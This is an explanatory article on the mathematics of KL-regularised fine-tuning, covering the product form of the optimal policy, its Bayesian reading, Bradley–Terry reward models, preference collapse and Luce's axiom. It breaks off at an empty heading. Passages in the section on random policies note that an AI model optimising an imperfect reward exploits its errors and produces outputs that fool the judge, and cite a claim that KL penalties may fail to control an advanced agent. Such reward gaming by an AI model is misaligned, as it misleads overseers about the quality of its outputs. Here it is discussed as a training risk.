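# Do fine-tuned language models' outputs equal base likelihood times a preference softmax?

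## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material or towards a different goal, to make its responses useful to people. One standard kind of fine-tuning gives each response a numerical score, called the reward, and pushes the model towards high-scoring responses while penalizing it for moving away from the starting model. This training problem has a known optimum, in which each response's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The claim that a fine-tuned model's outputs equal base likelihood times a preference softmax is a simplified statement of this result.

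Psychologists have proposed that when nobody has set a goal, the probability of a thing coming to mind follows how common it is multiplied by a softmax of how good it is. This is nearly the same form as the claim about language models, which is why the models are compared with people here.

### The probability of a whole response

Before a model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks and the like. A vocabulary holds on the order of ten thousand of them or more. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the network outputs one probability for each token in the vocabulary, and only for the next position. It never outputs a probability for a paragraph. That number comes from multiplication. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a formal account of these systems for mathematicians,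 write the probability of a sequence as a product over positions. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to y_T, the product is

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

This step is exact, because every probability distribution over sequences factorises this way. Suppose the prompt is a question about the capital of France. A model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, a full stop after it 0.5, and then the marker that ends the response 0.9. The response "Paris." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27.

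In the claim, "likelihood" means the probability of an exact string of tokens, not of the idea it expresses. If a model spreads a probability of 0.9 over thirty wordings of one answer, each wording has an average probability of only 0.03. Long responses are very improbable even when they are good. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is why researchers add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities.

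Papers on fine-tuning often call the model being trained the "policy" and write it as π. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and for a language model the action is the response.

### Softmax and KL divergence

A softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each number and divides by the sum of the results:

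softmax(z)_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. Dividing all the scores by a positive number β first controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the highest-scoring options. With β = 0.5 the top option's probability rises to 0.87, and with β = 2 it falls to 0.51.

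Ordinary language models use a softmax to convert the network's final token scores into next-token probabilities. The preference softmax instead uses rewards as its scores and ranges over entire responses, so its denominator has one term for every text the model could produce. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ texts of a hundred tokens, which is too many to sum over in practice.

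The penalty in fine-tuning uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average of the log-ratio between their probabilities, where the average runs over the distribution that moved:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, yes and no. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37. If training had changed nothing, it would be zero. If the starting model instead gives yes 0.99 and no 0.01, and training brings both to 0.5, the divergence is 1.61. That is more than four times as large, although the amount of probability that moved is only a little larger, 0.49 against 0.40. The divergence is large when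 training makes a rare response common, and infinite when it makes an impossible response possible. Swapping the two distributions in the first example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so it matters whose probabilities are used as the weights in the average.

### The usual order of training

Developers first train the network to predict text by adjusting it to give high probability to the text in a huge collection. For Meta's Llama 3 models, the collection had about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues. The resulting base model continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on fine-tuning with human preferences, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible document.

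Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The training objective stays the same, but the data is now a much smaller set of prompts with good responses, and the model picks up the habit of answering. In the third stage developers train on scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they favour, and the language model then trains to maximise

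average reward − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from it. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small β lets the reward dominate. Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, solve the same problem directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Others replace human judgement with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

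InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern, went through the three stages in order. RLHF Book gives the sizes as roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Recipes have grown since. Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short round of RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through supervised training, then reinforcement learning, then both again. Leading commercial models now go through many rounds, and their developers do not publish the full details.

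### The claim in exact form

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the optimum of the penalised objective. In the notation above it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. They treat the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the exponential factor as the evidence that revises it. Others call π* the target distribution, since it is what the training aims at.

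The slogan departs from this formula in two places, one of them harmless. A product of two probability distributions does not add up to one, so "equal" has to mean "equal after rescaling". Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a bland one with reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a helpful one with reference probability 0.1 and reward 2, and let β be 1. The preference softmax gives them 0.12 and 0.88. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.107 and 0.088, and rescaling turns these into 0.55 and 0.45. The helpful response has a much higher reward but is still less likely than the bland one, because its reference probability is so low. Its final probability would be 0.86 with β = 0.5 and 0.15 with β = 4.

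The word "base" is the more serious departure, because the reference model is usually not the base model. RLHF Book describes the penalty as a distance from the starting point of the optimisation, and after supervised fine-tuning that starting point is an instruction-tuned model. Usage varies in the literature. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the pretrained model as the reference in a short primer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) first allows either the pretrained or the supervised fine-tuned model, then settles on the latter. Baptista and colleagues also allow either.

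How much this matters depends on how much supervised fine-tuning changed the model's probabilities, and the change can be large. Suppose it raised the probability of a plain, direct answer from 0.01 to 0.6. The base model's probability would then be too low by a factor of sixty, even before the formula accounts for preferences. RLHF Book compares models before and after post-training on the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continued it with George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, an executive order, a gambling law and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B gave the name and his dates in office and stopped. The score-based stages of training account for only part of that difference.

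One can always write a formula that starts from the base model by including a correction factor, the reference model's probability divided by the base model's. But that factor depends on the example responses the developers collected and doesn't involve a reward. A training recipe with several rounds has one factor for each round. "Base likelihood" is therefore already an approximation, and whether it is close enough depends on the model.

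The formula also assumes the penalty used in the objective above. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* explains that the target distribution depends jointly on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. Changing the penalty may therefore change the shape of the target distribution.

### Four readings of the claim

Even with the reference model in its proper place, someone who asserts the slogan could mean any of the following:

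1. The optimum of the training objective has the product form.
2. The model that comes out of training has the product form.
3. The text that users receive follows it.
4. The "preference" in it is what people prefer.

These are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

A mathematical proof establishes that the optimum is a product for any reward, reference model and β above zero. The result doesn't depend on whether training reaches that optimum, so it provides no information about any actual model.

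A claim about trained models has to be tested by measurement. Korbak and colleagues argue that defining a target distribution should be kept separate from approximating it, because either can go wrong without the other. The network may be unable to represent the target. To check a real model, one would take a set of responses, compute how far training raised or lowered the log-probability of each, and see whether those log-ratios rise linearly with the reward, with a slope of 1/β. This requires the reference model, the reward function and the value of β, and for most commercial models outsiders have none of the three. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from open models or from the developers.

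The network supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks the actual tokens. Baptista and colleagues treat decoding separately from training, and it can be random or deterministic. A rule that always takes the most probable next token produces the same text every time for a given prompt, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. So a model could match the target distribution perfectly while its outputs did not follow it, and testing the claim on outputs requires knowing the decoding settings.

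The "preference" in the formula is r, a number from a reward model, which is a proxy that developers fit to a limited set of human judgements. The people who supply those judgements often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite figures showing that pairs of annotators agreed 68% of the time in a 2020 summarisation project and 72% of the time for InstructGPT, where chance alone would give 50%. They add that most projects recruited their workers only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. It is therefore hard to say whose preference r represents. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that, because the standard methods assume a single preference model and users differ, it is unclear whether the tuned models satisfy users even on average. Finding out would require comparing rewards with what a broad range of people want, since even a perfect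 fit between a model and its target distribution would not show that the two match. In RLVR the word "preference" does not apply, because when the reward comes from checking a sum, for example, the exponential factor measures correctness.

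## Why the optimum of KL-regularised training is a product

The proof that penalised training has a product as its optimum takes only a few lines. It handles one prompt at a time, so the notation here leaves the prompt out. Training looks for the distribution π over responses that maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model.

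Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is also the least likely. Let β be 1. A policy identical to the reference has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so J is 0.5. A policy that always produces C has an average reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference is log(1/0.1), or 2.30, so J is −0.30. Some policies between these two have a higher J than either.

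### Finding the optimum

Imagine moving a little probability from one response to another. At the maximum no such move can raise J, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. Its worth on response y is the derivative of J with respect to π(y):

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β

The last β appears because the slope of p log p is log p + 1. Call the common value λ. This is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising something under a constraint, which here is that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the expression equal to λ and solving for the policy gives

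log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β

The last term is the same for every response, so it affects only the overall scale. Exponentiating both sides turns the sum of logarithms into a product, and rescaling the product to add up to one gives the target distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

*Learning When to Think* (2026) goes through the same steps and points out that Z is the mean of exp(r/β) over responses that the reference model generates.

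In the example at β = 1, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.600 for A, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 for B and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739 for C. Their sum, Z, is 2.154, and dividing by it gives target probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. These satisfy the condition that led to the product, because the reward minus the log-ratio is 0.77 for A (0 + 0.77), B (1 − 0.23) and C (2 − 1.23). At β = 0.5 the target probabilities are about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, and at β = 0.1 C has more than 99.9% of the probability.

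The product form depends on the logarithm in the penalty. If the penalty were β/2 times the sum of squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, the same reasoning would give a sum instead of a product, π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, as long as no probability fell to zero.

Fan (2026) notes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that J is strictly concave, meaning it curves downwards everywhere, so a point where no small move helps must be its only maximum and not a minimum. The derivative also grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero, so the optimum keeps some probability on every response the reference model could produce.

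The result applies beyond language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and to work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). He says researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it independently.

### The objective as a distance from the target

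The derivation above locates the best policy without showing how much worse the others are. A different proof does both. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm of the penalty:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm is Z times π*(y). Taking Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so J is largest only when π is π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, which uses no calculus. The divergence in the last line differs from the penalty in the objective, which measures distance from the reference model.

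It follows that any policy falls short of the best possible score by exactly β times its divergence from the target, a fact that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses to measure how far a policy is from optimal. Here are four policies for the three-response example at β = 1:

| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective J | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
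| Target | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Preference softmax alone | 1.58 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.07 |

In every row the last two columns add up to 0.77, which is log Z. The preference softmax, used alone as a policy, has one and a half times the target's reward, but it is so far from the reference that it scores barely higher than no training.

### From the exponential to the preference softmax

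The derived formula contains exp(r/β), while the claim about fine-tuned models uses a preference softmax, which is exp(r/β) divided by its sum over all responses. That sum is the same for every response, so it cancels when the product is normalised.

At β = 1, the preference softmax gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.054, 0.073 and 0.067, which add up to 0.194. Dividing each product by 0.194 gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 again. The sum, 0.194, is the probability that a response drawn from the reference model matches one drawn independently from the preference softmax. The target is the distribution of the response when the two draws match.

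Dymetman works out the special case in which the reference gives every response the same probability. The target is then the preference softmax itself. For a language model, such a reference would produce strings of random tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A preference softmax over all possible texts would also produce mostly gibberish unless the reward model scored every kind of gibberish extremely low. In the product, the low probability of gibberish comes mostly from the reference factor. This factor also keeps Z finite whenever the rewards have an upper limit, whereas the softmax's denominator can be infinite if responses can be arbitrarily long.

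### Comparing two responses

Z is a sum over far too many texts to compute for a real model, but it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the optimum:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Subtracting this equation for one response from the same equation for another removes Z, and rearranging gives

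log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

The log-odds of the two responses under the target equal their log-odds under the reference plus their difference in reward divided by β.

In the example, the reference odds of C against A are one to six, which gives log-odds of −1.79. C's reward is 2 higher than A's. At β = 1, the target log-odds are therefore 2 − 1.79 = 0.21, and C is 1.23 times as likely as A. At β = 0.5, they are 4 − 1.79 = 2.21, and C is about nine times as likely. The two responses are equally likely at β = 2/log 6, or about 1.12. At any larger β, A is more likely despite its lower reward.

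Adding the same number to every reward does not change the target. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless one knows the scale of the rewards. Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, whatever β is. So if a checker gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, the target favours correct answers as a group but does not change their frequencies relative to one another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the target as the starting policy tilted exponentially by reward.

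All of this concerns complete responses, whereas a network outputs one token at a time. The target has a product form at each token too, but the second factor is no longer the reward, since an unfinished response has none. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives the replacement, a value for each partial response:

Q(partial response) = β log (average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing it)

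The optimal probability of the next token is its reference probability times exp(Q/β), rescaled. Suppose A begins with "No" while B and C both begin with "Yes". The reference model starts with "Yes" 40% of the time, and finishes with B three times as often as with C. At β = 1, Q is 0 for "No" and 1.36 for "Yes", so the target starts with "Yes" 72% of the time, which is the combined probability of B and C. Q for "Yes" is higher than the average reward after "Yes", 1.25, because the exponential gives extra weight to the best continuations. To reproduce the target exactly, a network would therefore have to predict at the first token how the reference model would finish the response and how well each ending would score.

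### What the proof assumes

The proof allows π to be any distribution, but a network must use the same finite set of parameters for every prompt and may be unable to represent the target. The proof also assumes exact maximisation. Fan notes that practical algorithms optimise approximations to J, and he does not claim that they reach the optimum.

The reward function has to stay the same throughout training. If developers retrain the reward model halfway, the target changes too. The formula also needs a fixed β above zero, and not all training runs have one. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes an early project that kept adjusting β to hold the divergence near a chosen level, and a more recent run with β set to zero. With no penalty, every policy that produces only top-scoring responses is equally optimal, so the objective doesn't determine a unique policy.

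Finally, a response must have nonzero probability under the reference model, because otherwise the penalty for producing it is infinite, whatever its reward. Language models meet this condition in theory, since a softmax never outputs exactly zero. In practice, a response that the reference model makes 10²⁰ times less likely than another still needs a reward about 46β higher to become equally likely. Training can make an unusual response common, but if the reference model almost never produces that response, the reward must be very large or the penalty very weak.

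### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results into a posterior. Korbak and colleagues take the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the target as the posterior.

This is more than a resemblance only if exp(r) is a probability, so their proof requires rewards of zero or less. Their example is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Its exponential is that probability, and at β = 1 the target is the reference model conditioned on its output being inoffensive.

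Subtracting 2 from every reward in the three-response example leaves the target unchanged. The rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and their exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can be used as probabilities because none exceeds 1. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep each one with the probability given by its exponential, we keep every C but only about one A in seven. We keep about 29% of all draws, and among these A, B and C have frequencies of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which are their probabilities under the target.

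In these terms, β controls how heavily the evidence counts. Halving β squares each exponential, which has the same effect as observing the evidence twice. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, describe training with no penalty as an infinite update, in which the model treats the reward as absolute truth. A commenter on their post suspected that real penalties are weak enough for training to resemble an update on fifty copies of each example.

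How literally to take the Bayesian reading depends on the reward. Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood because in general it isn't the probability of anything observed. Hubinger and colleagues contrast two rewards for images. One gives 1 to an image with a cat in it, which matches a clear condition, and the other measures how beautiful people find an image. The second could lead a model towards beautiful scenes, one rater's taste, or imitating someone who wants the rater's approval. Even the cat reward imposes its condition only partially at β = 1, since it makes images with cats 2.7 times as likely relative to the rest but doesn't exclude the others. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using its logarithm as the reward, which would make the Bayesian reading exact at β = 1.

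Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward alone makes text repetitive and less fluent, whereas generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to penalised training. They therefore attribute the success of penalised training to distribution matching. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) adds that the penalised objective can be written as the average of r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y). This quantity differs from an ordinary reward because it contains the policy itself, so a response is worth less the more often the policy produces it. The optimum therefore spreads its probability over several responses, whereas an ordinary reward always has an optimum that puts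 all the probability on one.

### Should the best policy be random?

Critics of the Bayesian reading object to treating this spread as a virtue. They argue that the best action is not random, so an ideal policy has zero entropy and always gives a prompt the one response that looks best on the available information. Someone who wants the shortest route through a maze gains nothing by choosing at random among several short ones. If variety is useful, as when a model makes ten attempts at one problem, the reward should include it by scoring an attempt lower the more it resembles those that failed. On this view, the penalty is mainly an aid to training that keeps the policy trying different things and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up with.

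Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, one would not want a model that produced only the highest-scoring text. They concede in a footnote that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the best output, but reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is and that its single most probable output is often poor. The point about uncertainty is fair, but the second point does not answer the objection, because the critics want the response with the highest reward, which need not be the most probable one.

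A better reply is that no reward is perfect, and a policy that maximises an imperfect one without restraint will end up exploiting its errors. The reference model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it contains much information about sensible responses that the reward model lacks. If the policy stays close to the reference model, the reward model needs to be accurate only on fairly ordinary text. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that many rewards are meaningful only up to a certain level, and that pushing beyond it invites outputs that merely fool the judge.

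Suppose the reward model in the example gives C a reward of 2 when its true value is −1. The zero-entropy policy always produces C and gets −1. The target at β = 1 averages 0.04, and the untrained reference averages 0.20. The penalty prevents most of the damage, although no training would be better. If the reward model were right about C, the same penalty would lower the average reward from 2 to 1.06.

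With a perfect reward and a single answer to give, the critics are right, because any probability on A or B lowers the average. With the rewards developers have, some pull towards the reference is a sensible precaution, though it is less clear how far it can be trusted. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that when the reference is a Bayesian model predicting what a trusted policy would do, a KL penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. People also disagree about the model's purpose, which mathematics can't settle. Someone who wants a decision-maker will value closeness to human text only while it improves the decisions, but someone who wants a model of human knowledge and reasoning may value it for its own sake.

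## How human comparisons become the preference factor

The proof above takes the reward as given. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's choices between pairs of responses, and turning those choices into numbers requires an assumption about how choice depends on quality. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952.

### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a reward and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

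P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards mean an even split. A reward difference of 1 means that 73% of choices go to the better response, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The difference is the log-odds of the raters' choice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from noisy judgement: if raters perceive the difference in quality with a random error that follows a logistic distribution of scale one, and choose whichever response seems better, their choices follow Bradley–Terry.

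Going from pairs to larger sets requires a further assumption, Luce's choice axiom, that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. The probability of choosing each option is then a softmax of the rewards, which is the preference softmax at β = 1. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on.

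To fit a reward model, developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise the average of

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss on one comparison is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. If ten raters compare the same pair and six choose A, the total loss is lowest when the model predicts a 60% chance of A, which means a reward difference of log(6/4), or 0.41. Xiao, Li and colleagues, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove more generally that with unlimited data from raters who follow Bradley–Terry, the fit recovers the true rewards. When a dataset has only one judgement per pair, the network has to infer a 60–40 split from similar pairs. If it memorises the pair instead, the loss keeps falling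 as the reward difference grows, which is one reason to stop training early, as Xiao and colleagues did.

Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so a reward of 3 on one prompt doesn't indicate a better response than a reward of 1 on another. As shown above, the target distribution doesn't depend on that constant either. Developers often subtract an average reward to keep training stable. Xiao and colleagues note that a separate average for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so developers can use an average over all prompts instead.

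When two responses differ in reward by 1, the odds are always 2.72 to 1 that a rater prefers the higher-reward one. This gives β a concrete meaning as long as nobody rescales the rewards afterwards.

### Why the factor differs from the raters' preferences

Putting Bradley–Terry rewards into the target distribution gives, for any two responses,

target odds = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

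Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and 60% of raters prefer A, so the odds in favor of A are 1.5. At β = 1 the target reproduces the 60–40 split. At β = 0.5 the odds are squared, which gives 69–31, and at β = 0.1 they are raised to the tenth power, which gives 98–2. At β = 2 the split is closer to even, at 55–45. The preference softmax therefore equals the raters' distribution only at β = 1, and a smaller β enlarges the majority.

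An uneven reference model adds a second distortion. If it gives A 10% of the pair's probability and B 90%, the target at β = 1 gives A only 14%, although 60% of raters prefer A. A β of about 0.16 would restore the raters' 60–40 split for this pair, but pairs with other reference splits would need a different β. If the reference model already gave A 90%, no positive β would work, because any positive β would raise A's share above 90%.

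### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues call these distortions algorithmic bias, since they occur even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores the minority's preference, preference collapse. A small β can cause it. At β = 0.1, a 70–30 split among raters becomes more than 99 to 1. A lopsided reference model can cause it even at β = 1. If the reference favours B by 99 to 1 and 60% of raters favour A, the target still favours B by 66 to 1. Other f-divergence penalties keep the reference probability as a factor, so switching to one doesn't remove the bias.

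To see whether such lopsided references occur in practice, they generated two responses to each of many prompts and computed how the reference model divided its probability between the two. They did this for two of Meta's models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response often had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. They suspect length is responsible, because longer responses are less probable.

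That explanation also weakens the argument. There are many more long responses than short ones, so a model can split its answers evenly between two opinions and still give any two particular texts very different probabilities. Collapse between exact strings is therefore poor evidence that a minority opinion has disappeared. Checking for that would require adding up the probabilities of all the responses that express each opinion.

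Their remedy is to choose a penalty whose optimum is the raters' distribution itself. They ask which function R(π) would make the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) largest at the softmax of r. The condition for a maximum leads to a differential equation,

π R″(π) + 2 R′(π) + 1/π = 0

whose solution is −log π plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, so the objective becomes average reward plus entropy, with no β and no reference model. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching.

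But dropping the reference model brings back gibberish. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 after standard training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48, but one of its samples ended by repeating the word "thank". Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only where the reference probability is at least a threshold α and keeps a KL-style penalty elsewhere.

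They tested it on a public dataset of 112,000 training comparisons and 12,500 test cases. Their main measure, the matching divergence, takes a pair of responses to each prompt and computes the KL divergence between the model's split and the reward model's split. Zero would be a perfect match. These are the settings behind the improvements of 29% and 41% that they report:

| Model | Training | Matching divergence | Length | Perplexity | Entropy | KL from reference |
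|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Standard | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 | 0.02 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Matching, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 | 0.04 |

The matching divergence fell at every β tested, for both models, but the other columns make this result harder to interpret. Responses became more than twice as long, and entropy fell even though the method adds an entropy term to diversify the output. Standard training moved the models so little that its scores probably reflect the reference models more than the optimum of penalised training. The thresholds are also puzzling, because the theorem concerns whole responses, but a threshold as high as 0.3 makes sense only for single tokens. A response of a hundred tokens almost never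 has a probability that high. The experiments show that the modified penalty brings a model closer to its reward model on this measure, but not that it preserves minority opinions.

Matching the raters' proportions isn't always desirable either. Xiao and colleagues want it only for prompts that have no single correct answer. If 30% of raters mistakenly pick a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, the model shouldn't give that answer 30% of the time.

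### How well Bradley–Terry fits human choices

The calculations so far assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, but some of their judgements don't fit its format. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes in which people compared answers from two models. Of these votes, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". One can count a tie as half a vote for each side. But "both are bad" concerns the overall level of the two answers, which the model can't capture because it leaves a constant unknown for each prompt.

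Where raters do choose, Bradley–Terry can be tested on triples. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the log-odds add up, so about 69% should prefer A to C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, and that this condition generally fails when raters give different amounts of attention to different pairs. Ratings can also meet the condition and still be misleading. A consistent preference for familiar formats or short answers fits Bradley–Terry, and the reward model then learns to score it as quality.

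A reward model fails to represent majority preferences when they form a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three raters produce one if they rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Each majority is two to one, yet the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if there are no such cycles. They also prove that, with at least three raters who rank responses according to a Luce model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

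The second theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Under that ranking model, the expected split on every pair follows Bradley–Terry exactly, so the cycles come from polling a limited panel. One cycle among a vast number of responses is also weak evidence of how badly a reward model fits the rest. Data are needed to establish how often the preferences of large groups form cycles over real model responses.

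There is better evidence against Luce's axiom. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) cites work showing that the ratio in which people choose between two options changes when a third is added that nearly duplicates one of them or is clearly worse than one of them. Suppose raters split evenly between a formal reply and a casual one. If we add a rewording of the casual reply with the same reward, the softmax gives each text a third, so casual replies get two-thirds even though no rater has changed their mind. Every answer has a huge number of wordings, so a preference softmax over texts favours answers with more of them. The reference factor, which pure preference matching drops, prevents this in the target distribution because the reference model divides an answer's probability among its wordings.

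Adding an option can even reverse the order of the fitted rewards. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses B, R, G, another 40% rank them R, G, B, and 5% rank them G, B, R. Then 60% prefer B to R. With comparisons of B and R alone, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the target gives B a probability of 98%. If the data instead include equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, R beats G by 95 to 5, while B beats G by only 55 to 45. Because R has the better overall record, the Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward 0.29 higher than B's, and the target gives R about 95%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a similar reversal in a simulation. A policy that had given R almost no probability gave it nearly all once a third option was present. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) describes the flaw as mild in the usual procedure of fitting a reward model to pairs and then optimising the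 policy, which suggests that reversals this large are uncommon.

### What one score leaves out

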